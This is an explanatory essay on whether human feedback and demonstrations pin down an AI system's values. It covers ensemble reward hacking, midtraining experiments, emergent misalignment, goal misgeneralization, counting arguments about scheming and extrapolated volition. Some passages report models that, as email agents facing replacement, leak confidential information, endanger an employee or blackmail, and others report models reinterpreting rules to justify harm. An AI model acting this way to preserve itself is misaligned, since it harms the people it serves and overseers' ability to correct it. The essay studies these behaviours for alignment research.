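*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If five models all give an answer a score of 6, its quality may be 6 with no errors, or 1 with an error of 5 in every score. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is too.

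They also calculate how much an ensemble gains from extra members. If the errors of n models are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2. When Afrin and Shihab tested four real reward models, they were worth about 1.5. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another model's scores, and any error in that yardstick looks like an error shared by all four.

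Mixing base models helps only if their errors differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics, using the average rating from four models of different families that were prompted to evaluate each solution. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the average rating kept rising.

The researchers could detect this decline because mathematics problems have answer keys. Open-ended questions don't, and a second automatic judge may be a poor substitute. When Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For questions about values, a developer would have to ask people what they think of the new answers, and could start with the assistant's lists.

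## Can the same demonstrations teach different values?

The same demonstrations can teach different values, at least in one small experiment. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a language model on identical chats about cheese. One copy came to favour affordable things in general, and the other came to favour America. They differed because they had trained on different documents beforehand, not because of the random seed. The evidence that a seed alone can produce such a split comes mostly from small game-playing agents. In one much-studied kind of language-model fine-tuning, all the runs turned out about equally bad.

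### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Developers teach chatbots partly by demonstration, fine-tuning them on sample chats in which the assistant replies as it should. These chats don't necessarily include the reasons for the replies. In this experiment, the assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might say this because they value cheap, widely available food or because they value American products. The preferences might also be only about cheese.

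In work linked to a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Li and colleagues started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had gone through pretraining but no chat training. They first trained each copy on artificial documents about the assistant's taste in cheese. The first copy's documents explained this taste by affordability, and the second copy's by support for America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats and tested them on subjects the chats didn't cover. The first copy consistently preferred the more affordable options in areas like art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

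The document stage, which the researchers call "model spec midtraining", comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its models should behave.

The pro-American set in the published *Model Spec Midtraining* collection contains 6,400 documents, including surveys, product reviews, podcast transcripts and audit reports, that describe Llama, an assistant made by Meta. About 1,400 of them cover its "core nationalistic philosophy" and about 1,600 cover what makes a cheese American. The documents state the value outright, so the model didn't have to infer it from a list of cheeses. The model's political opinions still went well beyond the documents, whose subject was cheese.

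Li and colleagues also gave some models the documents followed by general chats with nothing about cheese, and these models extended the value less than those given the documents and the cheese chats. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents have to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together isn't enough.

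Li and colleagues used four seeds and report averages with standard errors. With four runs, the standard error is half the standard deviation, so single runs varied about twice as much as the error bars show. Four runs also can't rule out rare exceptions. If one run in twenty learned the wrong value, all four would still learn the right one about 81% of the time.

The experiment shows that the chats were ambiguous, but not that the pipeline was underspecified. The chats fit either value and the documents determined which one the model learned, so a pipeline that includes the documents may produce much the same value every time. To test the seed's effect, researchers could fine-tune many copies on the cheese chats with different seeds and no documents. If some copies leaned towards affordability and others towards America, the seed would have caused the difference. If they all leaned the same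 way, ordinary pretraining would already have determined the value, much as it gave reward models built on Llama and Gemma different leanings.

### Harmful choices by an email agent

Li and colleagues also tried the method on higher-stakes behavior. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and finds out from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were chats with one question and one answer, so the models had to apply what they learned to a very different situation.

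| Model | Harmful choices at the start | After demonstrations with written reasoning | After documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

These are large reductions, but the documents had already introduced the models to the principles they needed for the new situations in the test. The documents discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and they drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

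The documents' advantage over demonstrations alone also depends on the number of demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied this number from 1,250 to 80,000, using one seed. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do equally well, and Qwen3-32B needed 10 to 60 times fewer. But at the largest scale, Qwen3-32B made almost no harmful choices with or without the documents if the demonstrations included written reasoning. Enough demonstrations with reasoning may therefore work as well as the documents, at least on this test. The Decoder adds that the study covered only one form of misconduct and didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

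Rules can be as ambiguous as demonstrations. Li and colleagues wrote three model specs around the same five rules and repeated the training with each. Some models reinterpreted a rule to justify harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rule was meant to prevent. The rate in Qwen2.5-32B was 20% with the bare rules, 12% when the spec added more detailed rules, and 2% when it instead explained the reasons for the rules. In Qwen3-32B the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

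### Does the effect last?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The team listed good traits, then used a larger model to generate documents describing a Gemini with those traits and example chats showing those traits. Fine-tuning on the chats improved behaviour on all four tests in unfamiliar situations, including a long conversation with a simulated therapy client who has delusions. Training on the documents helped on most of the tests.

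The team took many weeks to get the documents to work at all. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked about important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The training also often damaged the model's other abilities. The team didn't pair one set of chats with two different explanations, so the follow-up doesn't test the main claim of the cheese experiment on a larger model.

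One of their mistakes is a simple case of ambiguous demonstrations. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, so they generated chats in which the assistant did this. The model then always asked for clarification, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If every request in the chats was unclear, "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" fitted the chats equally well. Adding chats with clear requests would separate the two rules, and the team found that mixing ordinary chats into the data helped with problems of this kind.

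Later training can also weaken what a model learned from the documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model compassion for animals, through documents and through questions and answers with similar content. The documents worked better at first, but their advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the model trained on documents received 5.12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text and the other received 0.19 million.

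OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger experiment in which a related kind of document had little lasting effect. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on 230,000 about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in subjects such as math and coding.

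On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three versions still differed in the expected order. But on five of seven chat tests, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad examples scored about the same. The version trained on good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

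These documents were fictional scenarios about AI systems in general, whereas Li and colleagues' documents explained the model's own values. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training, so there were no later demonstrations for the documents to explain. The result therefore doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, but it is a reason to doubt that the effect would survive heavy reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

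### Bad financial advice

In one well-known case, repeated training runs seem to learn the same values even though several sets of values fit the demonstrations. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a chatbot on insecure computer code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and other narrow data, such as risky financial advice, can also cause it. From the financial data, a chatbot could learn either to give bad advice about money or to give harmful answers in general.

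In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that fitted the financial advice equally well but produced less harmful answers to other questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with several learning schedules, which determine how the size of the optimiser's steps changes during training. Some schedules shrink the steps steadily. Others repeatedly enlarge them again, which might carry a run from one low point on the loss surface to another. An AI judge scored the model's answers to the other questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

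The researchers searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score. The largest score difference they found depended heavily on how many questions they asked.

| Number of questions | General user questions | Questions that test for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.76 | 15.72 |
| 50 | 10.18 | 9.55 |
| 100 | 8.71 | 4.92 |
| 200 | 4.05 | – |
| 320 | – | 2.14 |

As with ordinary test scores, most of the apparent difference between runs was noise from a small test. If the choice of questions were the only cause, going from 24 to 320 questions should shrink the gap by a factor of about 3.7, roughly the square root of the increase. It shrank by a factor of about 7, so there is no sign of a real difference. The score depended mainly on how well a run had fitted the bad advice. On the 320 questions, runs with a better fit tended to give more harmful answers (the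 correlation between training loss and harmlessness was 0.75).

This makes it unlikely that an engineer could get a better-behaved model from the same data just by changing the schedule, but it doesn't show that no such model exists. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the runs may all have reached the same low point, or different ones that lead to the same misbehaviour. All the runs started from one chat model, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. Separately pretrained models might still differ, as the BERT models did. Models with similar average scores can also make different mistakes, as the ones that predicted kidney injury did.

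Some evidence suggests that the starting model influences how narrow fine-tuning generalizes. Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each question. They could use these recordings to predict between 22% and 52% of the variation in how harmless its answers to different questions would be after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and much easier to reach in training. This would explain why the runs agree. Both solutions are available, but training is strongly biased towards the broad one, as it is towards simple functions. The finding counts against the idea that training leads to a random one of the values that fit. But the easier solution here is the harmful one, so the bias isn't reassuring. The finding also leaves open what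 happens when two broad values are about equally easy to learn, which may be true of affordability and support for America.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Ambiguous training also produced a consistent result in an earlier experiment with game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its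 designers didn't intend.

Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several random seeds. They name underspecification as a cause, and the agent's inductive bias apparently favours moving to the right.

However, two parts of a single agent learned different goals from the same training levels. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor moved the agent straight through it in all 114 cases. Neither part had learned to value the coin.

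When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) instead asked a person to settle the ambiguity in *CoinRun*. Their algorithm, which resembles DivDis, used unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two hypotheses about what the reward was for. The person looked at an image illustrating each hypothesis and chose the right one. After more training, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of the new levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a program that simply kept moving right. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is harder to reproduce.

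Seeds did matter in another game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if it cared about colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their seed. Most also strongly preferred the gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

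The likely reason is that the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. An agent that relies on the green grid can recognise a green line, while one that relies on the red grid can't. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in a related test the agents' preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in their choices between a gem and a line.

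If Ramanauskas and Şimşek had used only the red line, they would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. The CoinRun agents might also behave differently from one another on a test that nobody has tried, as might the models trained on bad financial advice. Some differences are also rare. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

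### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used similar mazes to study how earlier training affects what an agent learns later. They trained 12 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced another 96 agents. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

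The agents' choices were mostly consistent. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each object a score, predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. After training on the second object, the agents still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent valued the second object's new feature less than it would have without the first stage.

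Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each colour and shape has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its two weights. In the simplest version, training on an object raises both of its weights equally until its value reaches a target T:

increase in each weight = (T − current value) / 2.

All other weights stay the same. In an invented example, T is 4 and every weight starts at zero. One agent trains only on a red diamond, and another trains on a red cross and then a red diamond. Both then choose between a black cross and a black diamond.

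| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Preferred black object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 | Diamond (88%) |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | Cross (73%) |

Both agents go through the same final stage of training and value a red diamond at 4, so a test with red diamonds wouldn't distinguish them. They make opposite choices between the black objects only because their first stages differed. The cheese experiment has the same structure, with documents in place of the red cross.

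The full model allows some features to attract more learning than others, and in these agents shape generally counted for more than colour. It has 57 fitted parameters and predicted the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze, better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. An alternative based only on the last stage of training did worse. Another left out the order of the stages and did almost as well as the full model, so the goals an agent had trained on mattered more than their order. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so chance may account for some of the differences between individual agents, as it did among those that had learned to find a yellow line.

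## Does it follow that feedback fits many different extrapolations of human values?

Human feedback does fit many different extrapolations of human values, but this is almost trivially true and doesn't show that training will produce a bad one. Experiments can test whether training keeps producing the same extrapolation, but varying the random seed can't settle whether one of them is correct, because that is a philosophical question.

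Suppose people have rated thousands of messages to the bereaved, and the messages they prefer both reduce suffering and help the reader live with the loss. Then somebody invents a pill that permanently removes all grief. A system that learned to reduce suffering would recommend the pill to a mother whose child has died, while one that learned to help people live with their losses might not, even though both fit the ratings equally well.

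### The argument in steps

1. Models that fit the same data equally well can behave differently on new kinds of input.
2. Human feedback covers few of the options that a far more capable system could create.
3. Nothing else in training fixes the system's judgments on the remaining options.
4. Therefore, a good fit to the feedback does not single out one extrapolation of human values.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong. Copies of BERT that fit the data equally well differed widely on sentences with subject and object swapped, and reward models that fit equally well often chose different summaries. But premise 1 is only that models *can* diverge, and sometimes they don't. All the copies of BERT failed on passive sentences, and the CoinRun agents ran past the coin whatever their seed. So we can't infer from premise 1 how often models will diverge on values.

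Premise 2 is surely true if we count options, but the number of options matters less than it seems. In the model with two features, one well-chosen example settled what a million others had left open. If human values depended on a few qualities in a simple way, a modest amount of well-chosen feedback could settle judgments about things nobody has seen. The premise should instead say that new options will separate qualities that go together in the feedback. That seems likely, because inventing something often means getting one quality without the others that usually come with it. Sweeteners give the taste of sugar without the calories, and the pill gives relief without the person coming to terms with anything.

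Premise 3 is false as stated. A finished model gives some judgment on every option, so something in training must have determined that judgment. Models trained on the same chats about cheese learned different things depending on whether they were also trained on documents about affordability or about America. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different leanings after identical feedback. A more defensible premise is that we know of nothing in training besides feedback that reliably determines these judgments the way people would want.

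The conclusion doesn't need premise 3. If two sets of values fit the feedback but disagree about the pill, fit can't distinguish between them, regardless of pretraining. Premise 3 is needed only for the stronger conclusion that training as a whole doesn't reliably determine which set a model learns either.

### Three claims of uniqueness

Somebody who says that feedback determines an AI system's values may be making any of three claims.

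| Claim | What kind of question it is | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only one value function fits the feedback | Mathematical | No, almost trivially |
| Training returns nearly the same one each time | Empirical | It depends on the pipeline and the test |
| One extrapolation is correct | Philosophical | Open |

The first claim fails because changing a fitting value function's score for one option that nobody rated, such as the pill, produces another function that fits exactly as well. This is true for any finite feedback and any learner flexible enough to represent the change, including a bird classifier, so it gives no special reason to distrust learned values. The identifiability theorems are more informative because they show that ambiguity can remain even when the values are assumed to have a form, such as a weighted sum, that rules out such arbitrary changes.

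Anyone making the second claim has to say what counts as "nearly the same" and what varies between runs, such as only the seed or the base model too.

Experiments with seeds can't settle the third claim, because they compare models only with each other. If a hundred runs all recommend the pill, the pipeline is consistent on this question, but the runs may share a mistake, as the reward models did when they all favoured lists. If the runs split evenly, at least half are wrong when the question has a single correct answer, but the variation may be harmless when both answers are acceptable.

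### Skills, values and borrowed concepts

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from tests of skill. When a copy of BERT mixes up who visited whom, it has misread a sentence, which isn't evidence of strange values. Grammar questions have right answers, and stronger models can learn those answers from other data. GPT-4o did far better on HANS than BERT did. Perhaps runs disagree mostly because the models are incompetent, and the disagreement will fade as models improve.

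Some of this underspecification will probably disappear as models become more capable. But the two-feature model works the same way whether it predicts entailment or approval, and a disagreement about values can remain however skilled the models become. A very capable system might predict exactly what the mother, her doctor and her priest would each say about the pill, and it could still either recommend the pill or advise against it. The CoinRun agents were a small example of this, since they avoided obstacles well but went past the coin. The grammar and imaging results are therefore only indirect evidence about values. The results from reward models and maze agents are more relevant, though there are fewer of them.

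A better objection is that a language model has processed an enormous amount of moral discussion in pretraining before it receives any feedback. *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, rough notes from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that for values common in the pretraining text, the model may only have to learn a "pointer" to something it already represents. Feedback would then select from a short list of human concepts instead of building a value from nothing. Selecting a concept like compassion would also determine how the model extrapolates it, because people have written a great deal about mercy, painkillers and kind lies.

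This would help explain how chats about cheese could change a model's opinions on transport and fashion, and it makes bizarre extrapolations much less likely. But the cheese experiment shows that even a short list of familiar concepts can contain two that fit the same feedback. "Reduce suffering", "help people live with their losses" and "tell people what they want to hear" are all familiar human ideas. Forethought expects training to fail to instil values that a model is often rewarded for violating, such as honesty on subjects where raters hold strong but mistaken opinions. On those subjects, feedback would select the wrong concept.

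### What counting can show

Some people go further than the argument set out here and infer that an AI is likely to have a bad goal from the number of goals that fit its training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise an argument of this kind from a report by Joe Carlsmith. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other aim later. According to the argument, a very wide range of goals could lead a model to scheme and so earn high reward, while a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn it. Other things equal, training should therefore be expected to produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to give the possibility substantial weight.

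Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form and a false conclusion. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get every training problem right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give arbitrary answers to new problems and are right about once in 19,999 times. If training picked one of them at random, the network would practically never add correctly, yet networks do learn to solve new problems of this kind.

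Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance elsewhere, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training passed many such solutions and still reached 98.5% accuracy on held-out data.

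Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which is even harder for goals than for the cubes in a standard puzzle they mention. In the puzzle, a factory makes cubes of unknown size. If the sides can be up to 2 cm and all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is one half. If all volumes are equally likely, the chance is one eighth, because such a cube has a volume of at most 1 cm³ out of a possible 8.

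A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that a proper count, of weight settings instead of functions, doesn't predict memorising. Suppose a network's weights hold 30 bits of information. A function that takes 10 bits to specify leaves 20 bits free, so 2²⁰ settings, about a million, produce it. A function that takes 25 bits leaves five free, so only 32 settings produce it. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found when they drew weights at random.

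This rescues the counting argument, but another commenter objects that the conclusion now depends mostly on the assumption about simplicity. We would need to know how simple the intended values are for a network compared with the alternatives, and nobody does. One participant believes that unwanted generalisations vastly outnumber the wanted ones even after weighting by simplicity. Another points to CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected the agent's goal. An enormous number of strange goals also fit those levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

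I think the critics of counting are right that a large number of fitting value functions doesn't make a bad one probable.

The argument in steps still holds, because it requires only that training can reach two different extrapolations, which experiments can show without any counting. In the addition experiments described earlier, for example, only some training runs produced models that could add longer numbers.

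Belrose and Pope also cite the close relation that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar data and on new data, but that relation barely helps to tell retrained copies apart. They estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument isn't enough to support this estimate, because removing a reason for a high probability doesn't establish a very low one. They briefly offer other reasons, such as a bias in networks towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes little.

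### Flies or black dots

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a precise goal that someone could get wrong. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog is trying to catch flies or small black dots. Black dots in the frog's surroundings are usually flies, so either aim would feed it equally well, and natural selection can't favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no exact inner goal. In their view, goals are descriptions people give of behaviour, and evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

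They may be right about goals, but the models still disagree. A frog in a laboratory either snaps at black pellets rolled past it or doesn't, and two AI systems can likewise give the mother opposite advice, whether or not we credit them with goals. Premise 2 is about situations that a system was unlikely to meet in training, some of which a capable system would bring about itself.

### When small differences matter

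The differences between extrapolations may be too small to matter. The accuracy of retrained image classifiers on sketches varied by only a quarter of a percentage point. Similarly, two sets of values that agree about nearly everything might lead to much the same world.

This is reasonable for a system that chooses among a few ordinary options, but less so for one that searches widely for the best option, because such a search doesn't return a typical case. Suppose a learned set of values is accurate except for one option in a million, which it rates far too highly. The chance of finding such an option among 64 drawn at random is about 0.006%. Among ten million, the chance is above 99.99%, and the system will choose that option because it has the highest score.

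Belrose and Pope describe an imaginary hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick one that the classifier misjudges, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They use the example to argue that stronger search wouldn't turn the system into a schemer that blackmails the administrator, though it would still lead the system to stop treating patients.

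The damage also depends on whether each extra unit of a good adds as much value as the last. In an invented example, a system divides its resources between happiness and knowledge. It learned to weight happiness at 0.6 and knowledge at 0.4, but the right weights are the reverse. The table compares constant returns with diminishing returns, where the value of each good grows with the square root of the resources spent on it.

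| Returns | Share for happiness, learned weights | Share for happiness, right weights | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Diminishing | 69% | 31% | 8% |

With constant returns, a modest error in the weights means the system puts everything into the wrong value. With diminishing returns, the system loses little because it still provides a good deal of both values. But if it had learned to pursue happiness alone, it would lose 45% even with diminishing returns. An extrapolation that omits a value can therefore do far more harm than one that gives it slightly the wrong weight.

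### What people would want if they knew more

If one extrapolation of human values is correct, something must make it correct. One candidate is what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start from those wishes.

In the essay's simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The case is much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who is asked how to program an AI. He would need years of education to answer, and he would probably write different programs in different possible futures. Small accidents during that education could thus lead him to different answers, much as small accidents in training do for models.

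Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating the wishes of all humankind, including the wish to be better people, and acting where the results agree. Three rough measures indicate how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

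The word "coherent" describes where the AI should act, but people's wishes may not converge. Where they spread out, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should also require more agreement to steer towards a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. With enough spread, the proposal would fail because there would be no answer to what humanity wanted.

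A note added to the essay makes the rules about agreement optional for a first version, so they are better read as a sketch than a design.

Extrapolating values also requires choosing a method. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, and would accept any of them that made the world a good place to live. He is more concerned about programmers looking through many possible outcomes for one they like than about the AI's random seed affecting the result. He would allow the programmers three tries, which gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). A developer who trained a hundred models that fit the feedback equally well, then deployed the one whose opinions they liked best, would have up to 6.6 bits and would be using their own values to settle what the feedback left open.

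Extrapolating further may also make agreement harder to find. A commenter on *CEV*, a discussion of the proposal, argues that people's ideals differ more than the wishes they form under everyday constraints, and would therefore look for what people have in common before extrapolating. The order could change the result, and it is another choice that people's wishes alone don't determine.

### Does careful reflection have one endpoint?

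Moral philosophers already have a method for extending judgments to new cases, called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made central to the field. A person starts with considered judgments about cases and looks for principles that explain them. Where the two conflict, the person revises either one until they fit. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant knowledge from other fields.

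The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* discusses the objection that different people may reach different equilibria, and that one person may have several. Rawls accepted that the starting judgments and the course of reflection might affect the result, and set the matter aside. T. M. Scanlon advises finding the step at which two people diverged and asking whether one of them made a worse decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified, which Scanlon regards as pluralism, not relativism. Philosophers can reasonably accept this and go on disagreeing, but a developer with one system to deploy still has to choose between the views.

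Some of the variation comes from things people consider irrelevant. The encyclopedia cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgments, and expertise didn't reduce the effect.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten reasoners who use a version of this method. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and each reasoner's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance. With the central case YYYN and a tolerance of 25%, the principle covers cases that differ from YYYN in at most one of four features. If the reasoner then meets NYYY, which differs in two features but intuitively belongs, changing the central case to either NYYN or YYYY would cover it equally well. The last row of the table extends their example to a case the reasoner hasn't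 met.

| Case | New centre NYYN | New centre YYYY |
|---|---|---|
| YYYN, the old centre | Covered | Covered |
| NYYY, the troublesome case | Covered | Covered |
| YYNY, not yet considered | Not covered | Covered |

A reasoner can also change the tolerance, override the intuition or postpone the case. When the ten reasoners started from different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. They diverged less when they shared a starting principle, but still often. Having more intuitions made them diverge more, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They tended to agree only if they also met the cases in the same order, ranked the features alike and resolved conflicts in the same way. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that such agreement may reflect similar choices rather than anything about the subject itself. The same caution applies to training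 runs that agree because they share a base model.

The simulation probably exaggerates how far real people would diverge. In most of the runs the intuitions were random, so there was no pattern to discover. The reasoners never talked to each other or reopened a case they had judged, which made early choices permanent. Any two reasoners also counted as disagreeing if their final principles differed at all. The model shows that careful reflection can lead to different endpoints even from the same starting point, but it can't show how many endpoints human morality has.

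### Keeping several extrapolations open

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the earlier argument about irrational planners, has worked on what an AI system should do in situations its values don't cover. He co-wrote *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that calls this problem "model splintering," which happens when the world changes and the concepts that defined a goal stop fitting the world. The primer argues that aligned AI must be able to extend such concepts safely to more general situations.

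Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* give the example of a Croatian communist who was also a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could hold strong but underdefined preferences. While Yugoslavia existed, the same choice could often satisfy the person's loyalties to Croatia, to communism and to Yugoslavia. After the country broke up in the early 1990s, no choice could satisfy all three. Even a close observer of how this person voted and argued in 1985 might not have been able to tell which loyalty they would put first, and the person might not have known either.

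In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong said that a value sometimes has a clear extrapolation and sometimes has "multiple routes you can go down". When there are multiple routes, a system can keep several extrapolations open and act cautiously between them. On a small scale, the CoinRun algorithm kept two hypotheses open and asked a person to choose between them. When nobody can choose yet, caution would mean preferring actions that every remaining extrapolation accepts and that people can later undo. For example, a system unsure about the grief pill might offer one that wears off after a week.

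This protects people only if a good extrapolation is among those the system keeps. If the extrapolations all came from one base model, they might all lack the same value. Forethought suggests teaching models early to consider a range of moral perspectives and to take the possibility of moral error seriously, since these principles could help even if training gets other values wrong. But a model would also have to learn them from a limited set of examples, and could extend them in more than one way.

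Keeping more extrapolations lowers the risk of leaving out a good one, but it also makes it more likely that any given action will be wrong according to at least one of them. Withholding the pill until everyone agrees is also a choice, because it leaves the mother grieving in the meantime.
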